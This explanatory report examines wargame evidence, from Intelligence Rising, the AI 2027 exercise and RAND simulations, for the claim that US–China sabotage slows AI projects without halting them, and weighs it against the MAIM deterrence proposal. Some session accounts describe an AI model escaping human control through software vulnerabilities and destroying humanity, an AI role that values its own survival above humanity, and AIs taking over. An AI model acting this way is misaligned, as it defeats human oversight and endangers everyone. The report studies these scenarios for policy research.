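# The "Superintelligence Rising" wargame and the claim that US–China sabotage slows AI projects without stopping them

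## The claim and the deterrence proposal it was aimed at

In April 2025, David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported that in two wargames about the race to build advanced AI, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. He called one of the games "Superintelligence Rising", probably a mistake for Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe as an exercise for exploring possible AI futures. The other game comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Abecassis used the observation to argue against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal published in March 2025. Under MAIM, each country would hold back from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, because it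 expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. If sabotage can only slow a project down, countries have much less reason to hold back.

Both games are tabletop exercises, also called wargames. In these facilitated role-plays, teams act for governments or companies, announce their actions, and then learn the results. A team playing China might announce that its intelligence service will corrupt an American company's training run, the long computation that produces a model. A facilitator, a rule or a roll of the dice then determines how much damage the attack does, and play continues.

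### What Abecassis reported

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses the games in three sentences. Abecassis writes that covert sabotage by the two countries against each other's projects is "a common occurrence", and that it leads to a stable dynamic in which both sides keep making progress, but more slowly. He has not yet come across a scenario in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or even kinetic strikes (attacks with physical weapons) halt AI development, though he cautions that "It's obviously a limited sample".

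The limits of this evidence are hard to judge. He does not give the number of sessions, so "common" could describe most of thirty or three out of four. He also does not give their dates, say whether he played, facilitated or watched, or point to a written record of any of them. Nor does he say how large the slowdown was or which of his observations came from which game.

His remarks on covert sabotage are also better supported than his remarks on physical strikes. He repeatedly saw players use covert sabotage and can describe the result. He reports only that he never saw strikes end a project, which would also be true if players had hardly ever ordered one. The passage is best read as one informed person's impression of some games.

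The impression is also Abecassis's own, not MIRI's. The copy of the essay on MIRI's main website is part of a "Single Author Series", with a notice that the views in each piece are those of its named author and not necessarily those of MIRI as a whole. The essay uses the games as supporting evidence, after several technical arguments that sabotage would delay AI development without preventing it. Abecassis would have reached the same conclusion without the games.

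### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI). They argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has reason to interfere before the project is finished, because its survival is threatened whether or not the rival keeps control of what it builds. The system could destroy everyone if the rival loses control of it, and the rival may be able to dominate everyone else for good if it keeps control.

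In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Russia, they write, would take no comfort from American promises of peaceful use. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. A country that is only months ahead when it starts a recursion might be too far ahead to catch by the end. They think a recursion also raises the risk that nobody can control the resulting AI, because there would be little human oversight of the process, and that this would give even the country's allies reason for alarm.

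The watching state can threaten a "maiming attack", meaning sabotage that disables the rival's project. Abecassis sets out the proposal's options as a ladder. The lowest rung is covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run. Overt cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on datacenters and other infrastructure, and finally wider hostilities that put things unrelated to AI at risk. A state would climb gradually because each step gives the rival another chance to back down, and because the attacker cannot know in advance whether a mild attack will be enough.

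Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that sabotage of this kind is relatively easy, and much of the proposal depends on that claim. Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons for it. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Trying to fix these weaknesses would take time and make a developer less competitive.

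The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAD a state responds to an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first, against a project it regards as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A nuclear deterrent succeeds if nobody ever uses it, but a threat to preempt depends on how well the sabotage works, so the results of sabotage in a wargame are relevant to the proposal.

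MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that they cannot tell whether the paper describes how states will behave or how they should, and they confine themselves to the prediction. The ambiguity shows in the popular version as well. The op-ed in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* first forecasts that MAIM will become "the default regime" and then goes on to what the United States must do to make it work. A commenter who defends the paper underneath Wildeford and Delaney's post concedes that it could have been clearer, and separates the two claims:

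- The descriptive claim is that states already have the means to spy on and cripple any rival AI project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and that they will have a motive to do so if a rival threatens to pull far ahead or to lose control.
- The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes, for example by keeping computing power centralized, by making it visible to rivals, and by not hardening it against attack.

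Abecassis's report partly supports and partly contradicts the descriptive claim. Players did sabotage each other, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict states would, but they failed to cripple any AI project. This makes the recommendation look less attractive too, since there is little to gain from preserving a vulnerability that does not restrain anyone. "Stable" also means different things in the two texts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for a stability in which states hold back from the most dangerous projects, whereas the stable dynamic in the games was a somewhat slower race with both sides under constant attack.

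### Denial and punishment

Understanding the dispute over the games requires distinguishing two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes the unwanted action likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to fitting a car with an anti-theft device and leaving nothing valuable inside, so that a thief has less to hope for and tends to look elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment leaves the action possible but threatens a penalty for it, as a parking fine does. The driver gets the space but pays more than it was worth. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, writes that punishment aims to make even successful aggression seem not worthwhile.

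MAIM contains both denial and punishment. On the lower and middle rungs of the ladder, a state practices denial by attacking the AI project itself to make it fail. The top rung is punishment, where the state attacks or threatens other things that the rival values. The paper's central promise is that anyone who seeks an AI monopoly must expect competitors to disable the project before completion, and Abecassis treats this as a promise of denial. He also adopts the view from the deterrence literature that denial, where a state can credibly threaten it, tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment. But denial may not deter anyone unless it comes close to guaranteeing failure.

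Writers on MAIM use "denial" in two opposite senses. For Abecassis, the action to be deterred is building superintelligence, so denial is the saboteur's ability to make a project fail. Wildeford and Delaney want to deter the sabotage itself, and they use "denial" for the developer's ability to make an attack fail by hardening its datacenters and keeping rivals unsure where and when to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, where they propose deterring AI-fueled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. So does Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar whose work Abecassis draws on for his own framework. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

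If AI projects in the game keep going despite sabotage, denial has therefore failed in Abecassis's sense of the word but succeeded in Wildeford and Delaney's. From here on, this report uses "denial" in Abecassis's sense, to mean a saboteur's power to stop a rival's project.

### Seven conditions, and the one the games test

Abecassis judges MAIM against a checklist of what successful deterrence requires. In his vocabulary the deterrer makes the threat, the deterred party is the one it hopes to restrain, and a red line is the threshold that triggers a response. Under MAIM the United States and China each play both parts. His conditions, in paraphrase, are these:

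1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. The deterrer's will to carry it out, despite the cost to itself, is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the deterred party could gain.
7. The deterred party responds to costs and benefits when it decides.

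His main complaint concerns the first three and does not rely on the games. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis thinks that this comes too late, because a recursion might move faster than any response, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He also thinks the monitoring plan is circular, because states would use the threat of maiming to win inspection rights but would need something like those rights to know when the threat applies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Abecassis does not say what the players in his games could see of each other's work or what prompted them to attack, so his report is not evidence for or against MAIM on this point.

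Abecassis rightly does not treat the games as evidence about will, the fifth condition, even though players evidently sabotaged each other without much reluctance. A player who orders a cyberattack risks only a setback in the game, while a real government would have to consider the possibility of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

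Abecassis places the passage under the fourth condition, capability. He wants to know how effective maiming attacks can be, and the tentative answer from the games is that they can delay the rival. But the condition concerns credibility. McCallion stresses that deterrence works only if the adversary perceives the capability and the will behind a threat, so it depends on what the threatened government believes sabotage would do, even if that belief is wrong. A game might serve as a rough model of what attacks on datacenters achieve, in which case the result is only as reliable as the judgment of whoever decided the attacks' effects. Or it might show what people who think about AI for a living expect sabotage to achieve when they play national leaders. Abecassis does not say which he has in mind, but his surrounding arguments are all about the physical and technical effects of attack, which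 suggests the first.

Abecassis's conclusion about capability also bears on the sixth condition. Suppose a government gives its project an even chance of success. If a rival can reliably destroy the project, that chance falls to almost nothing, and the size of the prize hardly matters. If the rival can only delay it by six months, the chance stays roughly the same unless someone else gets there first, and in the games the other side was losing time as well. MAIM's own proponents say the winner would gain lasting dominance and everyone else would face subjugation or worse. Abecassis doubts that mere delay would deter a state that sees the stakes that way. He allows that leaders are often averse to risk, and that a high enough probability of failure might restrain them even where a strict calculation favored going ahead, but delay doesn't make failure that likely. He argues that an effective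 threat would have to include punishment, through attacks on non-AI assets or general hostilities, and that MAIM would then lose the relative stability that made denial attractive.

Abecassis's essay opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who in 2023 called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter. That proposal, like MAIM, assumes that an attack can forestall superintelligence, so Abecassis's doubt about strikes applies to both. He still favors deterrence, but he would move the red line to a much earlier point, such as the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters, and deter advanced AI development altogether instead of policing its last stages. The sabotage he saw in the games hit projects already under way, so it is weak evidence about whether states could keep a rival from assembling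 the chips in the first place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances.

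## Which game was meant, and how it decides whether sabotage works

### The name

The game that Abecassis called "Superintelligence Rising" was most likely Intelligence Rising, although the evidence is circumstantial. No separate record of a game with the longer name has come to light. Intelligence Rising was well established by April 2025, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) had profiled it a month before. It also fits the little that Abecassis wrote about the game in his essay for MIRI, since it is a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI in which American and Chinese teams can attack each other's projects. Abecassis could easily have confused the names because his essay was about a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*.

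"Superintelligence Rising" probably wasn't an earlier title of Intelligence Rising, given the game's history. Shahar Avin conceived the game at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the project had no name at first and took its present one after Avin received a seed grant and brought in collaborators. An early website used the name Intelligence Rising while the designers were still looking for test players. EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises*, a topic page last edited in July 2022, lists Intelligence Rising but not "Superintelligence Rising". The list is very short and nearly three years older than the essay, so the omission is weak evidence.

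A variant of Intelligence Rising is harder to rule out. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, uses a form to ask people who want to work on it whether they have played it "or another game by Technology Strategy Roleplay", which suggests that other games may exist. CSER counts five versions for different audiences and offers to tailor sessions to an organisation's needs. Players have also made their own versions. A forum post titled *AGI development role playing game* describes one with three-year rounds and an extra team for the AI alignment community. Somebody could have run a variant like this as "Superintelligence Rising".

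A correction from Abecassis, or an invitation or rulebook with the longer name on it, would overturn this identification of the game. He also does not say which version of it he saw, and the designers have changed the rules several times.

### From a three-person role-play to a set of rules

In July 2017 Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford, and acted out a possible future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to CSER, it "did not end well". Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to think about AI's future, that his conclusion there about the value of good role-plays led directly to Intelligence Rising.

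Accounts of the game usually date its development from 2018, when it was still free-form. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, such as president, technology executive or UN official, and could attempt anything they had time for. Avin and his co-designers wanted realism without too much caution, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. Players spied on each other and interfered with digital systems and AI hardware, so sabotage was part of the game before there were any written rules for it.

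Every free-form session was different, which made it hard for the designers to see patterns across them, so they created a semi-structured version with fixed roles and a set system for AI research. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces this version to a five-day workshop at FHI in late summer 2019. A second workshop followed in February 2020, and the game then moved online because of the pandemic. The designers simplified the research system for the online edition and added formal conditions for winning and losing.

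In-person play resumed in 2022. That November the game gained a formal organisation when Technology Strategy Roleplay registered as a charity in England and Wales, with "Intelligence Rising" as its working name. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, lists Avin as a trustee and shows income of about £232,000 for the year to April 2024.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects research on governing frontier AI. Abecassis wrote in 2025 and may well have seen this newer edition. Its sessions are less well documented because Gruetzemacher and colleagues exclude them from their study of 43 games.

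### How a session runs

Four teams usually play, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Intelligence Rising's player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, use Tencent and Alphabet as the companies, while Axios mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, and a shortened one takes about three. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, as well as a stock of AI "talent", the researchers it can put to work.

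Each round represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with each other and make their plans in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. These are open-ended, so a team can propose anything from a new law to a cyberattack.
3. Each team assigns all its talent to basic research or to developing products and capabilities. It can keep this allocation secret.
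4. All the teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves the choices together, dealing with secret ones in private.
5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world. This can include random events, as well as "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI that players may be able to mitigate.

Research follows a "technology tree", in which a team must master earlier technologies before attempting later ones. The online edition reduces the tree to two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and the other for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a broad collection of AI services that together would be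 similarly powerful. The designers call both "radically transformative AI". This is a lower threshold than superintelligence, so a session can end before anyone has built the kind of system MAIM is meant to prevent.

According to CSER, free-form sessions typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged, and sessions now often cover ten to fourteen years. Under the rules in the slides, a team wins by developing AGI or CAIS safely, or by keeping one of its power scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team builds a transformative system with insufficient safety measures, or if a shared global stability score falls to zero.

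Rapid progress is a premise of the game. Avin and colleagues acknowledge assuming fairly fast technical change, partly to make play more dramatic and partly because decision-makers would need preparation if such change came within decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate them or invest in foresight.

### Who decides what an attack achieves

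In the free-form game, the facilitator decided what every action achieved, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. In one session, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, and the facilitator also set the pace of technology. Avin and colleagues admit that results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or beliefs about how AI and politics work. They tried to compensate by keeping up with AI research and holding a debrief after each session, where the facilitator revealed anything still hidden and players could object to the rulings.

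The semi-structured game replaced part of this judgment with rules. CSER reports the change made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed. It affected research much more than sabotage. Research now followed a fixed procedure in which a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had put on a project. For policy actions, including sabotage, the facilitator had power scores and dice but still had to decide what a success meant, because no rulebook can list the effects of every action a player might invent. CSER says the designers later made unusual actions simpler to resolve.

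Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that facilitators of the online edition still had to make significant decisions on the spot, and that they made them somewhat differently. The paper's examples are the nationalisation of a company and the safety of an advanced AI system. It does not mention sabotage here, but sabotage is the same kind of open-ended action, and there is no obvious reason why facilitators would agree more closely about it. Some wargames have a "white cell", one or more people whose explicit role is to rule on actions. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator does this while also running the session.

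TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one such ruling, from a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The player slides don't connect an export ban to the probability of war, so the moderator had to supply that connection. A different moderator might have made it weaker or left it out.

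### A secret attack on a Chinese project

Suppose Tencent has put four units of talent on a new technology, and the American team wants to spoil the work. Since one of the team's two actions must be public, it can make at most one secret attack in the round. It announces a program to recruit researchers, and privately tells the facilitator that it will use its cyber power to corrupt Tencent's training run. Tencent commits to its own actions without knowing about the attack, though it may have spent one of them on cyber defence anyway.

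The facilitator resolves the attack by rolling several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. The Intelligence Rising slides don't give the number of dice rolled or the number of successes an attack needs, and the odds depend heavily on both. With three dice, for example, the attack has a 70% chance of working if it needs one success and a 26% chance if it needs two.

The slides distinguish only between success and failure, and leave the details to the facilitator's narration. A failed attack might go unnoticed, or Tencent might trace it to Washington and set off a crisis that lowers global stability. A successful one might waste a few months of computing time or drive away some of Tencent's researchers. The slides also do not specify whether the facilitator applies the damage before or after Tencent rolls for its research. Damage applied before the roll can affect this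 round's result, but if it comes afterwards, Tencent may already have the technology.

Now suppose that the damage comes first and the facilitator rules that Tencent loses half its talent. To put numbers on the effect, assume that research dice also succeed on a five or a six and that one success completes the technology, neither of which the slides state outright. Tencent's chance of finishing in this round is then:

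| Talent left on the project | Chance of finishing in one round | Average wait at two years a round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no damage) | 80% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 56% | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 33% | 6 years |

Losing half its talent would delay Tencent by about a year on average. Even with one unit of talent left, it would have an 80% chance of finishing within four rounds, provided that no further attack removed that unit. Tencent would keep trying, because the rules require every team to assign all its talent in every round. On these assumptions, an attack that removes part of a team's talent can only delay the project.

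Stopping the project for good would take more, such as the Americans eliminating all of Tencent's talent and preventing it from hiring more, or the facilitator ruling that the attack had damaged the project beyond repair. The published rules do not specify whether either is possible, how much damage kills a project, or how a damaged one recovers. The slides also allow "militarised action against other actors" without specifying what it can destroy. The session can also end before the project is finished, for instance if the Americans hold a three-point lead in cyber power for a full turn. That would be an American victory under the scoring rules, but it would not show whether Tencent could have rebuilt.

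A facilitator who thought a cyberattack or an airstrike could end an AI project was therefore free to rule that it had. If Abecassis did see Intelligence Rising, no published rule guaranteed that the projects in his sessions would survive, and their survival depended on what the players tried, the dice rolls and what the facilitators thought sabotage could do.

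## What recorded sessions show about sabotage

Written accounts of these games support Abecassis's claim that players often sabotage each other. The evidence that sabotage slows projects without stopping them is strongest where players cut off a rival's chips. Where players attacked a project directly, the accounts record many attempts but few results, and in at least one game the attacked project failed.

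### The study of 43 games

The largest body of evidence is Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study of Intelligence Rising, which covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Its findings are the judgements of three senior facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who each ran 15 to 20 of the games. They separately listed the storylines, strategies and behaviours that kept coming up, then together sorted their lists into twelve clusters. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the games, so the study describes what happened "often" or "in quite a few games" and does not count how many attacks succeeded.

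Hacking starts early in the game. Governments and companies both use it to steal and sabotage research, though governments do so more often. Some players prefer to bribe a rival company's employees for secrets. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) was among the most common events in all the games.

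Theft does not slow the victim down, because the victim keeps its model and the thief gains a copy. Late in the game, one bloc often leads in cyber power while the other leads in AI research. The bloc with more cyber power can then steal the other's work, sometimes even after the victim's companies and government have pooled their defences. If this happens in the last round, both blocs may build radically transformative AI. Abecassis lists espionage among the things he never saw halt AI development, but there was little reason to expect that it would.

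Attacks meant to stop a project are a better test of MAIM. The facilitators saw them in "quite a few games", where the bloc in second place attacked the leader to keep it from reaching radically transformative AI. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its research, or to steal the technology if they get in. In another, the US government and Microsoft attack a secret Tencent project. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give the outcome of either attack.

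Some of their general remarks support the claim and others count against it. They describe military force near the end of a game as a way for the runner-up to "slow down the leader", which is close to what Abecassis reported. But they also write that the success of a team's secret research often depends on whether it wins the contest between hackers and defenders, so some attacks presumably do make that research fail. They have frequently seen projects with strong safety work fail because a state that was behind started a conflict. It is unclear whether the fighting destroyed those projects or pushed them into deploying too soon. Occasionally one side gains such an advantage in cyber power that the game ends before anyone builds radically transformative AI.

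One online game that Gruetzemacher moderated, which may be among the 43, shows how an attack can defeat a project. By the participants' accounts, the teams spent years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most AI capabilities research, and Alphabet then openly broke it to pursue AGI. China, which had been secretly building up its cyber power since the first round, attacked Alphabet's headquarters with conventional weapons and damaged its servers with cyberattacks. This left Alphabet with a single unit of talent, and its roll for AGI failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China won the game through its advantage in cyber power and deployed Comprehensive AI Services after years of safety checks.

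Sabotage stopped Alphabet's project in that game but not AI development as a whole, since China went on to build a transformative system. MAIM only requires that an attack can stop the rival's project. This attack did so partly by luck, because Alphabet still got to roll and a better result would have given it AGI. Abecassis's wording does not distinguish between stopping one project and stopping all AI development, so it is unclear whether sabotage stopped any single project in his games while others continued.

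### Chips and escalation

The study's passage closest to Abecassis's wording is about chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that disruptions to the supply of computing hardware "tend to slow, rather than stop, AI progress", and that they also cause instability and mistrust. In their example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, which slows American companies' research. The US response lowers global stability even though the two sides contain the crisis.

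Players sometimes go much further. In around a third of the study's most recent games, China acted toward Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and its forces invaded and seized the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. This set American and other Western AI companies back "significantly", because they could buy chips only from plants elsewhere. China could gain if it got the factories running again. The facilitators do not say how long the setbacks lasted, but they warn that a real invasion could do more damage than the games showed, because the games assumed TSMC's Arizona plant would open in 2026 or 2027, although the company's schedule had slipped to 2028.

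A chip blockade also differs from the attacks central to MAIM. It limits what a project can buy next year, but the chips already in its datacenters keep working. It is unsurprising that projects survive this, and their survival is weak evidence of what would happen if someone corrupted a training run or bombed the datacenter.

The facilitators' experience of escalation differs from the stable dynamic that Abecassis described. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that gaps in cyber or military power between the American and Chinese blocs were destabilising. In one example, the global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth round, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI or hostile acts between the two countries. Players seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force, which may explain why they used them so readily. But a build-up of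 cyber power could be more destabilising than a military one, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

Late in the game, players deployed troops, fought with autonomous weapons and, in a few games, used nuclear weapons. War destroyed datacenter capacity and left fewer AI researchers, which would slow development. It also led to the loss of safety research and gave the teams a strong incentive to deploy whatever they had. The facilitators write that military conflict never improved a game's outcome, and that running the games left them much more worried about a war over AI.

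Both descriptions could be accurate if Abecassis was thinking mainly of the middle of the game, when sabotage is routine and nobody is close to winning. The attacks that worry the facilitators come later, when a rival is about to deploy. MAIM is meant to work at that point, so tolerable mutual sabotage earlier in the game would be weak evidence about whether it does.

### The session in Paris

TIME's account of the Paris session, which Gruetzemacher moderated, follows a single game to its end. In the game, the United States banned chip exports in 2026, which raised the odds that China would invade Taiwan. TIME does not report whether China invaded or how far the ban slowed Chinese research.

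The race continued anyway, and research breakthroughs brought human-level systems within reach by 2027. No team had put any resources into safety research that turn. Later in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found software vulnerabilities that let it escape human control, and eventually wiped out humanity with new nanotechnology.

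The article does not identify the team that deployed the model. If it was American, the ban may have held China back as intended, and the United States then lost control of its own system. If it was Chinese, the ban failed. AI development continued in either case, but the ban was a trade restriction, and the article mentions no covert or physical attack on an AI project.

### The AI 2027 exercise

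The AI Futures Project reports on its AI 2027 website that its exercise has been run more than 30 times, with players who included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The *AI 2027* scenario drew on about 25 such exercises, so earlier games helped shape the forecast on which later games were based.

The game's scenario starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that surpasses humans at programming, and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The largest act of espionage has therefore already happened before anyone makes a move. Both countries also start with a very capable AI, which makes it harder for either to end the race by attacking a single project.

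In its invitation to the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance describes a version that begins in January 2028. Players take the roles of the US government, the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months, and the session lasts three to four hours.

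Delays are much easier to see in these short turns than in the two-year rounds of Intelligence Rising. A six-month delay from sabotage is only a quarter of a two-year round, and the facilitator may hardly notice it. In the AI 2027 exercise, the same delay lasts between two and six turns, long enough for a rival to catch up or for a government to change its policy. If Abecassis saw sabotage slow both sides by a few months at a time, he probably saw it in this exercise, though he does not say so.

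Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has written about a session with a dozen players, and his post does not mention any sabotage between the United States and China. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and dice determined its values. It was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

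Adler explains that AI abilities in the simulation accelerate at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Progress is therefore the default, and an attack slows it only if the facilitator departs from the forecast. To halt development altogether, the facilitator would have to abandon the forecast that the exercise was designed to explore. A halt is still possible, but less likely than if the facilitator had to justify each step forward.

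One variant included the kind of physical attack that Abecassis had in mind. It began about nine months before superintelligence, with competent Chinese leaders who regarded both AI takeover and American dominance as unacceptable. According to a participant, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed datacenters and much of the world's stock of computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining computing power. The AIs still won easily. The participant does not say who launched the missiles or how long the strikes delayed anyone, but the result fits Abecassis's claim that even strikes did not stop AI development.

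The project has not published a general account of the sabotage in its games, and its descriptions focus on the setting and the roles. One interested developer, commenting on the recruitment post *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, asked for a write-up of the exercise because the website explained so little about how it worked. Abecassis's few sentences are some of the most specific public evidence about what sabotage achieved in this game.

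### What American advisers would consider

The research organisation RAND runs a different type of exercise, and has held hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the format that *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes, ten to sixteen people simulate a two-hour meeting of the president's most senior national security advisers. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor takes them through a prepared crisis in two turns, and they advise the president on how to respond. The exercises can show which options American advisers might be willing to consider, but not whether those options would work, because there is no Chinese team to resist or retaliate.

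*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario most relevant to MAIM. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

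In the published summary, "actions to counter China's AI progress" could include sabotage, or it could mean only measures such as tighter export controls. The advisers took the risk of escalation into account. How seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China depended on how large an advantage they thought the first country to build AGI would gain. This partly supports the prediction in MAIM that a state will consider interfering if it thinks a rival's lead could be decisive.

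In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, participants faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. They favoured very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The attack turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. If a government secretly sabotaged a rival's AI project, the rival might likewise blame someone else, and the attack would then damage the project without conveying any threat.

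The table below sets out the record for each study or session. "Not recorded" marks anything that the published accounts leave out.

| Study or session | Form of sabotage | Effect | Did development halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 43 games | Cyber and military attacks on the leading project | Some slowed the leader; length of delay not recorded | Not recorded |
| The same 43 games | Disruption of chip supplies | Slower progress and less stability; length of delay not recorded | Generally not |
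| Online game moderated by Gruetzemacher | Military and cyber attack on Alphabet | Alphabet lost all but one unit of talent and failed its roll for AGI | Alphabet's project failed, but China later deployed a transformative system |
| Paris session, TIME | Ban on chip exports to China | Higher risk of an invasion of Taiwan; effect on Chinese AI not recorded | No |
| AI 2027 session, Adler | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
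| Variant of the AI 2027 exercise | Missile strikes on datacenters | Loss of much of the world's computing power; length of delay not recorded | No |
| RAND, six runs, Predd and colleagues | Advisers recommended countering China's progress; methods not recorded | Not tested | Not tested |

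## Whether the games count against deterrence by denial

Abecassis's argument from the games needs three premises. The first is that sabotage never halted AI development in the sessions he knew of. The second is that the facilitators' rulings in those sessions were a fair guide to what real sabotage would do. The third is that the threat of delay alone won't deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. The first may well be true, but it shows little. The second is doubtful, and whether the third is true depends on what a government expects to happen if it holds back.

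### What a run of games without a halt can show

Halts could be fairly common and still not turn up in a handful of games. Suppose sabotage stops AI development in 45% of all sessions. Someone who watches five independent sessions still has a 5% chance of seeing no halt at all. After five sessions without a halt, the 95% upper bound on the halt rate is therefore about 45%. For *n* sessions the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

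| Sessions watched, none with a halt | Highest halt rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

Abecassis gives no session numbers, so these are hypothetical, and the calculation is not his. It also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the sessions as independent. If one facilitator who thinks datacenters recover quickly runs ten games, the results are close to a single observation of that facilitator's opinion.

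The bound also depends on how many times players tried each kind of attack. If they ordered missile strikes in only two of ten sessions, the upper bound on how often strikes halt development is 78%, not 26%. The bound for covert sabotage is tighter, because Abecassis saw it often. More sessions would tighten both bounds, but even a thousand would not show whether real attacks have the same effects as attacks in the game.

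The bound also covers only halts to AI development as a whole. MAIM requires just a single project to fail, which can still happen, as it did to Alphabet's project in one online game.

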